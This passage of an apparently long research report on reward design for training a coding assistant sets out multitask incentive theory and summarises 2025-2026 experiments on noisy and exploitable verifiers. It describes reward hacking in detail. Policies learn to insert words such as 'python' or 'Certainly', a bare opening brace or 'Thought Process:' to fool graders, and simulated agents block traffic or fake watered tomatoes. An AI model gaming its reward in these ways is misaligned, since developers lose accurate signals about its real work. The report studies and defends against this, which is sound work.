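| 8 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

If noise costs nothing, the employer uses only the reviews. As noise becomes more expensive, the employer shifts weight to the tests, and the programmer neglects maintainability. The employer accepts that neglect because better incentives would cost more than they are worth.

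#### Why a better measure may not get more weight

Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001) found in *Balancing Performance Measures* that making a measure more sensitive to a worker's action does not necessarily raise its weight, even if the measure is perfectly congruent with the employer's goal.

If *R* is 1 and the reviews become twice as sensitive to both tasks with no extra noise, their weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The incentive is the weight times the sensitivity, so the incentive for maintainability still rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

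Now suppose the reviews become twice as sensitive to working code but no more sensitive to anything else. Their weight stays at 0.5, and the weight on the tests drops from 0.5 to zero. Using the reviews to reward maintainability now also provides the whole incentive for working code, so the tests are no longer needed. A developer therefore can't set weights just by ranking the signals by quality, because each weight depends on what the other signals already reward.

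### From workers to trained models

These models describe people who dislike risk and whose ability to game a measure is fixed. A policy in training has neither property, and some of the models' conclusions depend on these properties more than others do.

#### Noise costs samples instead of wages

A programmer with unpredictable pay will want a higher salary for as long as the job lasts, but a policy has no such preference. Noise in its reward makes the parameter updates less accurate, which the developer can correct by averaging over more readings. In the two-task example, *R* would then fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of readings. If 1,000 expert readings correspond to an *R* of 1, then 10,000 correspond to 0.1, and the weight on reviews rises from 0.50 to 0.91.

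An employer may have a permanent reason to prefer a precise but distorted measure, while a developer has this reason only while readings are scarce. Budde gives an example of two measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, where the distorted one is better than the perfectly congruent one if the worker's risk aversion exceeds 2. Without risk aversion, the congruent measure would always be better.

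*Distorted performance measurement and relational contracts* (Budde, 2006) shows that, in a risk-neutral version of the model, the best weight on the distorted measure shrinks in proportion as the employer relies more on a measure of true value. It reaches zero when the measure of true value has full weight. This supports phasing out a distorted proxy as expert readings accumulate, provided that the experts have no shared taste.

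#### Neglect of unmeasured work does not depend on risk

Holmstrom and Milgrom say that risk aversion is not essential to their analysis. They prove that a homeowner should pay a building contractor a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. They assume that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks, and that the job is worthless without some care that nobody can measure. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the contractor to shift all effort from that care to finishing on time.

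A pretrained model is somewhat like this contractor. It already writes fairly tidy code before any reward is applied, so a reward for passing tests can destroy tidiness that the developer was getting without rewarding it. The all-or-nothing result is too strong, though, because it depends on effort moving freely between tasks. Working code is also often easier to maintain, and when it is, rewarding passed tests improves both correctness and maintainability.

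Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI without assuming risk aversion. They assume that an agent divides limited effort among several qualities and that the evaluation covers only some of them. A fraction λ of the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation, and the rest follows the developer's real priorities. For each quality, they calculate a distortion index, the effective weight divided by the weight the developer wants. An unmeasured quality has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest possible, and they prove that such a quality never gets more effort than it should and usually gets less.

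Developers can examine a reward model directly, so Wang and Huang propose calculating the index before deployment to predict which qualities will suffer. Ranking qualities by index is useful, but one of their corollaries, that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1, seems wrong. Total effort is fixed, so whether a quality gets too little depends on how its index compares with the others. If there are only two equally valuable qualities, with indices of 0.9 and 0.2, the effort the second loses goes to the first, which therefore gets too much.

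#### Gaming ability is not fixed

The exact weights in Frankel and Kartik's model depend on the response *mβ*γ, in which halving the weight halves the gaming because the penalty for distortion rises with its square. In training, a trick that raises the test score may carry no penalty. In that case, a lower weight slows the trick's spread but does not limit how far it goes.

The usual penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy can supply the missing cost. Suppose the tests' errors start out normal with variance *v*, and the developer subtracts τ times the KL divergence from the reward. Shifting the average error by *d* has a divergence of *d*²/(2*v*), so the penalty is τ*d*²/(2*v*). With a weight of *w* on the tests, the best policy for this reward shifts the error by

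*d* = *wv*/τ.

This is the response Frankel and Kartik assume, with 1/τ in place of *m* and *v* in place of γ. The differences in gaming ability in their model correspond here to differences between tasks, since some test suites leave more room for error than others. The two responses no longer match if the errors are heavy-tailed, or if the policy finds a kind of error that was almost absent at the start.

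Experiments with several rewards suggest that lowering a proxy's weight often does not reduce gaming proportionally. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models on a main reward such as correctness plus an easier one such as brevity. Lowering the weight on the easier reward delayed the collapse of correctness but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

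A safe weight for the proxy might depend on the model. Suppose a serious attempt at a problem earns the correctness point 60% of the time and never earns the brevity point, while a bare guess always earns the brevity point and nothing else. Guessing has the higher expected reward whenever brevity has a weight above 0.6. For a weaker model that solves 30% of problems, the limit is 0.3. Most training sets contain some problems that the model almost never solves, so perhaps no positive weight is safe for all of them.

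Li and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of training without a KL penalty, treating the two rewards equally makes the policy end up pursuing only the easier one, even if it starts out favouring the main one. They propose giving the easy reward only when the policy has also earned the main one, as some of the capped and multiplied rewards described earlier do. In their model this works for any positive weight, so the developer does not need to know how strongly the policy will respond.

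#### What a developer can still use

If gaming increases with the weight and is not concentrated on the best outputs, the direction of the adjustment still holds in AI training, so a weight fitted before training is too high to use during it. The size of the adjustment would not stay the same, because the 14 in the running example would grow as the policy learned new ways to game the tests. A developer would have to estimate it again during the run from new expert readings of current outputs. If those readings show that the tests have become accurate at a low weight, that does not justify raising the weight, since the low weight may be what made them accurate.

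Commitment is easier for a developer than for a college or a bank, whose competitors may punish it for ignoring useful data. It is also only necessary while the policy can respond. Suppose the developer trains with a weight of 0.22 on the tests and then freezes the model. The tests' error variance then stays at about 1.16. To choose among the frozen model's patches, the developer can safely use the regression weight of 0.30, which lowers the blend's error variance from 0.361 to 0.349. If the chosen patches later become training data, the policy can respond again, so the lower weight is better.

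## What reinforcement learning does with random and exploitable reward errors

Suppose a developer can train a policy on rewards from either a reviewer who is often wrong at random or a test that is nearly always right but accepts one particular trick. The test is more accurate on outputs collected before training, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that the reviewer can be a much better choice, though only if the policy finds the trick.

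### False positives, false negatives and *J*

Most of these experiments take the reward from a verifier. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs accepted, and the true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs accepted. Their difference is

*J* = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

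which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. It is negative if the verifier accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

If the errors are random, *J* measures how much of the learning signal survives. Let *c* be the share of a policy's outputs that are correct on some prompt. A correct output earns a reward of 1 with a probability equal to the true-positive rate, and a wrong one with a probability equal to the false-positive rate (FPR). The average reward is therefore FPR + *Jc*. The training algorithm subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves an expected value of

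- *J*(1 − *c*) for a correct output,
- −*Jc* for a wrong output.

With a perfect verifier, these values would be 1 − *c* and −*c*. Random errors multiply both by *J*, so when *J* is 0.5, the policy moves in the same direction but about half as fast. When *J* is negative, the policy moves in the opposite direction.

In the running example, a patch counts as good if its true quality is above zero, and each signal accepts patches that it scores above zero. One expert reading has a *J* of 0.39, and the tests have a *J* of 0.61. If no errors could be exploited, the tests would train the assistant about one and a half times as fast as single expert readings, and far more cheaply. As before, four readings per patch match the tests, and ten reach a *J* of 0.73.

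This reasoning assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong output. If it accepts some kinds more often than others, the policy can produce more of those, and *J* will fall during training.

### Training around *J* = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction in *Rate or Fate?* by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped the verdicts at random with chosen probabilities. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 training steps on about 10,000 problems. The model's accuracy on 594 other problems was 12.8% before training.

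| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

Learning changed direction at *J* = 0, as predicted. A *J* of only −0.1 destroyed nearly all the model's ability, although the length limit may have caused part of that collapse. Programs that exceeded the limit automatically got no reward, which probably pushed the real *J* lower.

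The two settings with a *J* of 0.3 gave different results because the algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. The difference between the expected values of correct and wrong outputs becomes

*J* / √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* = FPR + *Jc* is the average reward.

When the policy solves 12.8% of its problems, the verifier that makes only false negatives keeps 52% of the clean signal, and the one that makes only false positives keeps 23%. With the eight outputs per problem used in the experiment, the figures are about 33% and 27%. At equal *J*, false positives therefore do more harm than false negatives on hard problems, but less once the policy solves more than half its problems.

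Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up, because in their model any positive *J* eventually leads to correct answers. Their runs were too short to confirm this, and the policy trained with a *J* of 0.7 still finished 2.2 points behind the clean one. They also show, however, that with a KL penalty the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on *J*, so a developer who uses the usual penalty can't recover the lost accuracy just by training longer.

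### How much random error a policy tolerates

The most cited evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates random reward errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and, for a random share of them, flipped the reward for every answer. With 40% of the problems flipped, the model's best score on MATH-500 was 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where *J* is zero, training failed.

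Much of the model's early improvement from about 5% probably came from learning to answer in the required format, so measuring from that score probably makes the noisy run look more successful than it was. The same base model scored 64.6% before any training under the settings used in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Measured from there, clean training gained about 11 points, and the noise removed about a third of that gain.

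The noisy run also learned quickly, even though flipping 40% of rewards leaves a *J* of 0.2, which should slow learning to about a fifth of the normal speed. When Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to", the model's score still peaked at 70.21%, then fell as its answers grew too long to finish. They infer that training mostly brings out reasoning the model learned earlier. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about noisy rewards than it seems, because a large part of the gain did not require correct rewards.

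Other work supports this doubt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B or made it worse. Part of the Qwen gain may come from memory. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model, though only on two kinds of logic task.

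Models differ in how much noise they tolerate. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although *J* was 0.4, which predicts only slower learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the same model's best validation reward was between 0.643 and 0.678 at various noise levels, compared with 0.658 without noise. Each noisy setting had only one run, and final scores fell well below the best ones even with clean rewards, so these results don't show that Llama is robust to noise.

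The effect of noise also depends on how researchers add it. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single answers to have little effect. But according to Gupta and Joshi's survey, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found that single-answer flips did more harm in code generation. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of single answers led to a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points. Another study in the survey, which used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, found that random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points.

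Random errors usually seem to leave the direction of learning unchanged, but they can still reduce accuracy a lot when the training budget is fixed.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in the same training setup. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the correct answer was always known. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps per run, and in each run they added a different error to a perfect verifier. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions.

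| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
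| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

This is close to a direct comparison of a noisy reward with an exploitable one. The verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a *J* of 0.5 throughout training. The verifier that accepted answers containing "python" started with very few false positives, because the models rarely used the word. Yet the model trained with the random verifier reached 82.2% accuracy, while the model trained with the "python" verifier could hardly answer any question.

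"Delay" understates the harm in some of these results. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points below the clean run after 500 steps.

In the plateau cases, the policy learned the trigger and then stopped improving. When the verifier accepted nearly correct answers, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then got the same reward, which left the algorithm with almost no reward differences to learn from. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models opened their answers with the word, and their arithmetic was still mostly sound. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like a Python program and made up its output.

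Systematic false negatives did less damage because the policy could avoid them and still give correct answers. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. OLMo instead inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

#### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger to explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse. They score each answer with the true verifier, subtract the average for that question and divide by the standard deviation. The conditional advantage is the average of these values over the answers that contain the trigger. It is positive if answers with the trigger are correct more often than the others, and negative if less often.

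For example, suppose a model gives four answers to a question and one is correct. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A phrase's conditional advantage on this question is 1.73 if it appears only in the correct answer and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues then used about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. A phrase with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if it was rare at first, because reinforcing correct answers also reinforced the phrase. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage was harmful only if it was already common. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's initial answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it left the model repeating its instructions, with a final true reward of 0.02. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional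 advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of initial answers. The model stopped using the phrase and reached a true reward of 0.89.

To calculate conditional advantage, a developer needs some true verdicts and has to know which trigger to look for. The initial error rate is a poor substitute. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept nearly correct answers only on one side of the true value, it made fewer errors at the start but training went worse, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

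#### Triggers that work only some of the time

When "python" triggered a false positive only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi's explanation for this can't be right, because they attribute it to a low conditional advantage, which depends only on which answers are truly correct.

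A better explanation uses *J*. Suppose the trigger works with probability *p*. Among answers that contain it, the verifier accepts all the correct ones and a share *p* of the wrong ones, so *J* within that group is 1 − *p*. If the trigger always works, *J* is zero and the reward doesn't favor correct answers over wrong ones. If it works 80% of the time, *J* is 0.2. At 50%, *J* is 0.5, which is enough for ordinary learning to continue.

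The same reasoning shows how random error affects a blend. Suppose a test judges serious attempts correctly but always accepts a trick that produces wrong output. The developer gives the test a weight of *w* and a reviewer who can't be fooled a weight of 1 − *w*. If a serious attempt succeeds with probability *a*, its expected reward is

*wa* + (1 − *w*)(FPR + *Ja*),

where FPR and *J* are the reviewer's. The trick earns *w* + (1 − *w*)FPR. The serious attempt therefore earns more only if

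*w* < *aJ* / (1 − *a* + *aJ*).

With a perfect reviewer, the limit equals *a*, as in the earlier example of correctness and brevity. For a policy that solves 60% of problems, that limit is 0.60. It falls to 0.37 with one expert reading (*J* = 0.39) and to 0.48 with four. If the reviewer were the sole source of reward, random errors in its verdicts would only slow learning. When its verdicts are blended with another reward, those errors also weaken the protection against gaming.

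#### Occasional access to the true verifier

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the true verifier on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. When they used the true verifier on one step in ten, training that had previously plateaued was only delayed. In the "python" case, they had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse.

In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and gave no learning signal, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the true verifier. This is expensive if the true verifier is a person. With 256 answers per step, having a person check one step in ten for 500 steps takes 12,800 verdicts.

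Planted errors are simpler than real ones, and the experiments cover a single arithmetic task. The pattern held across three random seeds, several training algorithms, and a 32-billion-parameter model, but it depended on the starting policy. A small instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models did not affect it.

### When a more accurate verifier gives worse training

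Real verifiers can have exploitable errors that nobody planted. *From Accuracy to Robustness* studied verifiers for mathematics answers, using Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. Rule-based verifiers compare the final answer with a reference answer. They almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on average they rejected 14% of a strong model's correct answers, for instance because the model wrote 45° and the reference was π/4.

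To recover some of these, the researchers had a language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. The table shows each model's accuracy on the rejected answers and the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks at its best point in training. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted.

| Second checker | Precision | Recall | Policy's score |
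|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | – | – | 55.0 |
| General 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned to check answers | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |
| A different fine-tuned verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning made the small model better at judging fixed answers but worse as a source of reward. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply, but scores from GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a trusted judge, showed no such improvement. The policy had learned to exploit the fine-tuned checker, which accepted a single opening brace or a long run of gibberish as an answer. The policy's true performance then collapsed. On a second set of problems, it scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 for a policy trained with the rules alone.

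In these results, accuracy on fixed answers did not predict which verifier the policy would exploit. Higher accuracy does not always make training worse, since the verifier in the last row of the table was the most accurate of the three and the policy did not visibly exploit it.

Deliberate attacks only partly predicted whether the policy would exploit a checker's flaws during training. The general model accepted wrong answers made of empty symbols 23.6% of the time, but the policy never exploited this. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw, so a stronger one might. xVerify, a checker that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first, resisted nearly all the attacks, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

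The rule-based verifier also made many errors, but almost all were false negatives. They kept the policy's score about 2 points lower but didn't cause a collapse. Developers who can't make a verifier both accurate and hard to fool may therefore do better with one that wrongly rejects some good work.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Unit tests that let wrong programs through are a natural case of systematic false positives. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured their effect on training in a preregistered experiment, with the main analysis fixed before the data existed. All runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on the same 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Five runs used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and five used a newer set with about 105 per task.

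The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the larger tests. But when Zhang scored both groups of models with the larger tests on 292 new tasks, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

Some of the extra reward was legitimate. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives and found that many had failed only because the larger tests were faulty. But 47.57% (interval 36 to 61%) were truly wrong, so more than a thousand rewards still went to buggy programs.

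These rewards did not teach the model to write more bugs. The share of false positives among rewarded programs was the same at the end of training as at the start. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other models either, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a modest rise. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output.

Part of the reason is how GRPO assigns credit. If a correct and a wrong program both pass the tests, they get the same reward, so training does not favour either. It favours wrong programs over correct ones only when every passing program is wrong, which happened in 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program. The test errors also differed from task to task. A single brace got past the fine-tuned mathematics checker on many problems, but a wrong program that passes three weak tests on one task won't pass the tests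 on the next. That probably made the errors hard to exploit across tasks, even though each was perfectly repeatable.

The result may not hold for larger models or longer tasks. Training raised held-out scores by only about 2 points in both groups, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the original tests seemed to do slightly more harm, but the result was reversed with a second model.

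Zhang also found a way to identify, with little compute, the tasks whose tests accept wrong programs. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with where false positives later appeared. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives. The method finds only errors that the starting policy already makes, so it would miss exploits that the policy learns later.

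### Reconciling the results

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, published in October 2026, explains most of the apparent contradictions by separating three kinds of error:

- Random errors mostly slow learning, and lower the final score when training time is limited.
- False positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, even if they are rare at first.
- Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or hardly at all.

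Zhang's leaky tests belong in the last group, but other errors in that group do more damage. In one study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Replacing 10% of them lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. The errors reinforced mistakes that the model was already inclined to make, without any trick being involved.

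Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the verifier. One survey entry describes a language-model judge that accepted answers that were only a typical opening phrase. During training, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, most of them to empty answers. A developer who had trained with that judge only once could easily have concluded that it was safe.

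The fixes tried so far are incomplete. Fine-tuning this second judge on the tricks already discovered prevented all the collapses, but a new search still found inputs that fooled it 9 to 31% of the time. Methods that correct for known error rates help against random errors, but they assume the rates stay fixed, and no study in the survey had tested them against errors that a policy exploits.

The 58 studies cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. The studies' setups differ so much that Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of the effects, not their size.

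The survey also found no training studies of agents that do long tasks such as repairing real software projects, the case most like the coding assistant. Evidence on the verifiers for such tasks comes only from audits. In one audit, an attacker allowed repeated attempts got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. The audit shows that such tests contain exploitable errors, but not how often a policy would find them in training.

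Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the training reward. For a coding assistant, the trusted reward would have to come from experts reading the assistant's current patches.

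## Dividing costly measurements between training and independent checks

A developer can use expert time for labels that train the coding assistant, measurements that correct its reward, or checks of the finished system. These uses compete because a measurement that has shaped the reward is weak evidence of whether the reward worked.

### How the best mix of labels changes with the budget

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, were the first to map how to divide a budget between many cheap labels and a few good ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on yes/no versions of standard language benchmarks. High-quality labels were the correct answers, at a hypothetical price of $1 each, and weak labels came from a much smaller model, at $0.10 each. The researchers trained the model on the weak labels first, then on a separate set of high-quality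 ones. The table shows the most accurate mix at four budgets. The money column assumes the developer spends the whole budget.

| Budget | Weak labels as share of all labels | Weak labels as share of money | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | about 47% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | about 4% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes. With a very small budget, the developer can't afford enough labels of either kind for training to level off, so the money should buy as many labels as possible. With a medium budget, the model learns most of what it can from weak labels, and additional money is better spent on high-quality ones. With a very large budget, high-quality labels alone are enough. They count budgets from $1,024 upwards as part of this last, quality-dominant regime even though 30% of the labels at $1,025 are still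 weak, which makes sense because those labels take only about 4% of the money.

The boundaries between regimes depend on the model, and stronger models seem to leave the first two at a lower budget. Between 256 and 1,024 high-quality labels were enough to elicit most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge on a multiple-choice test, but did not reliably do so for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini needed only ten labels to reach 92%, though differences in how OpenAI fine-tunes its models may explain part of that.

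It also helps to choose which items get the good labels. When Mallen and Belrose bought good labels for the items the model was least certain about after training on weak labels, accuracy on a $257 budget rose from 77% to 79%, a gain about the size of the error bars. Choosing items this way requires the developer to pause training while people label them.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to rewards. The weak labeller was trained on 8,000 correct answers, more than the largest budget in the table could buy, so the results apply when a cheap labeller already exists. The model was also trained to imitate labels rather than to search for outputs that score well, so it could not exploit the weak labeller's mistakes.

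### What later work adds

Later studies suggest that cheap labels are worth buying only if something filters or corrects them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on pairs of compared answers. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to a small human-checked set barely improved the models. But when human-checked pairs guided the automatic filtering, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 of the resulting pairs beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, which would cost at most $350,000 at the estimated price of $0.10 to $0.70 each.

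*ACT as Human* (2025) matches the share of items people relabel to the AI labeller's error rate. If the AI is wrong on 20% of items, people should relabel 20%, and a second AI pass chooses which ones. That pass misses some mistakes, so models trained on the resulting labels were slightly worse than models trained on fully human labels. Adding a 10% buffer to the human relabelling nearly closed the gap in four of six datasets and narrowed it in the other two. An earlier method, HyPER, predicts which comparisons most need a human label. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), HyPER's experiments covered reward models and best-of-*n* but left open whether the gains carry over to training a policy.

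Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, derive a price condition for a related choice. Two AI models each predict the correct value for an item. For a low price, a person says which prediction is closer, and for a high price an expert supplies the true value. The developer wants to estimate some property of the data, such as an average. Some true values are indispensable, because without them the estimate does not settle on the right answer however many comparisons the developer buys. Comparisons are worth adding when

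price of a true value / price of a comparison > information in a true value / information in a comparison,

where information means what each adds to the AI predictions.

Passing this test does not guarantee a large gain. If a true value carries five times as much information as a comparison and costs 10 times as much, their formulas imply that the best mix lowers the error variance by only about 2% compared with buying true values alone. If it costs 100 times as much, the reduction is about 13%.

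A developer also has to divide labels between stages of training. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) varied the split between example answers, which a model learns to imitate, and data for the later preference or reinforcement stage. They found that a wide range of splits worked nearly as well as the best one. For most tasks, the splits that reached at least 90% of the best score covered between 55% and 75% of the possible range.

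The plateau carries over from small models to larger ones, which suggests a way to choose a split without testing several on the large model. The developer trains the smallest model in a family with five different splits, notes which come within 5% of the best, and uses the middle of that range for the large model. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, this split came within 5% of the large model's best result 94.3% of the time. With a 10% tolerance, the figure was 97.1%.

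These tolerances are wide. If the best split scores 80%, a split that scores 72% is within a 10% tolerance, and many of the effects that developers care about are smaller than eight points. The training data also came from the same kind of task as the evaluation. Still, the result suggests that a developer doesn't need to put much effort into finding the exact split, and can move some labels out of training altogether without losing much performance.

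### Three ways to combine signals in training

The simplest approach is to train on the cheap signal first and then on the better one, as Mallen and Belrose did. The model learns mostly from the cheap labels, and the good labels are then used to correct the errors it learned from them. This order is riskier if the first stage is reinforcement learning on an exploitable proxy, because if the policy learns to use a trick in nearly every output, the second stage has few differences in score to learn from.

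Another way to use both signals is to add them in a weighted reward. Each output then needs both scores, so a reward model usually has to predict the experts' scores. The weights can also be misleading, because a signal's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. If all of a policy's outputs for a task get about the same review score, the test scores determine which outputs training favours, even if their weight is small.

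The third way is to keep the proxy and use costly measurements to learn a correction to it. For the coding tests with the rare fault, a correction can take 10 points off the faulty patches without changing the other scores, whereas a blend can protect against the fault only by giving the tests less weight on every patch.

#### Repairing a reward step by step

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, developed a method of this kind, Preference-Based Reward Repair. The designer supplies a proxy reward and a reference policy, which can be an older policy or one built from simple rules. The repaired reward is

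proxy reward + *g*,

where *g* is a neural network that starts at zero. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Record runs of this policy and runs of the reference policy.
3. Show people pairs of runs, one from each policy, and ask which they prefer.
4. Refit *g* to all the preferences collected so far.

The refitting minimises the sum of three terms. The first is the usual penalty for disagreeing with people's preferences. The second keeps *g* close to zero on pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, to preserve what already works. For pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, the third keeps *g* close to zero on the run that people preferred, so the easiest way to fix the ranking is to lower the bad run's score rather than raise the good run's. This suits proxies that overrate bad behaviour, as most exploited proxies do. The second and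 third terms fade over the rounds in case the proxy has other faults.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulated tasks whose proxy rewards have known flaws. In one, the designer wants traffic to flow but the proxy rewards average speed, so the policy learns to block a motorway entrance with self-driving cars, which keeps other cars out. In another, the policy is meant to water tomatoes but finds a spot where they all look watered.

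After two rounds of repair, the method beat every alternative in three tasks and matched the best one in traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from preferences alone and correcting the proxy with the ordinary preference penalty. By the end, no alternative was ahead in any task, and the repaired policies beat the reference policy in all four. Removing the two extra terms made results worse and less stable. Using the new loss without the comparisons against the reference policy also gave worse results, except in traffic.

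The preferences came from a simulation based on the true reward, not from people, and each result averages only three runs. In the task of giving insulin to diabetic patients, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again. The correction covers behaviour that the policy showed during repair, but more optimization can produce new behaviour that it doesn't cover.

### Corrections that move the problem elsewhere

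Correcting for one known bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward model that tends to favour long answers. To counter this, they subtracted λ points from its score for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The table compares results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty they tried, each averaged over four runs.

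| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

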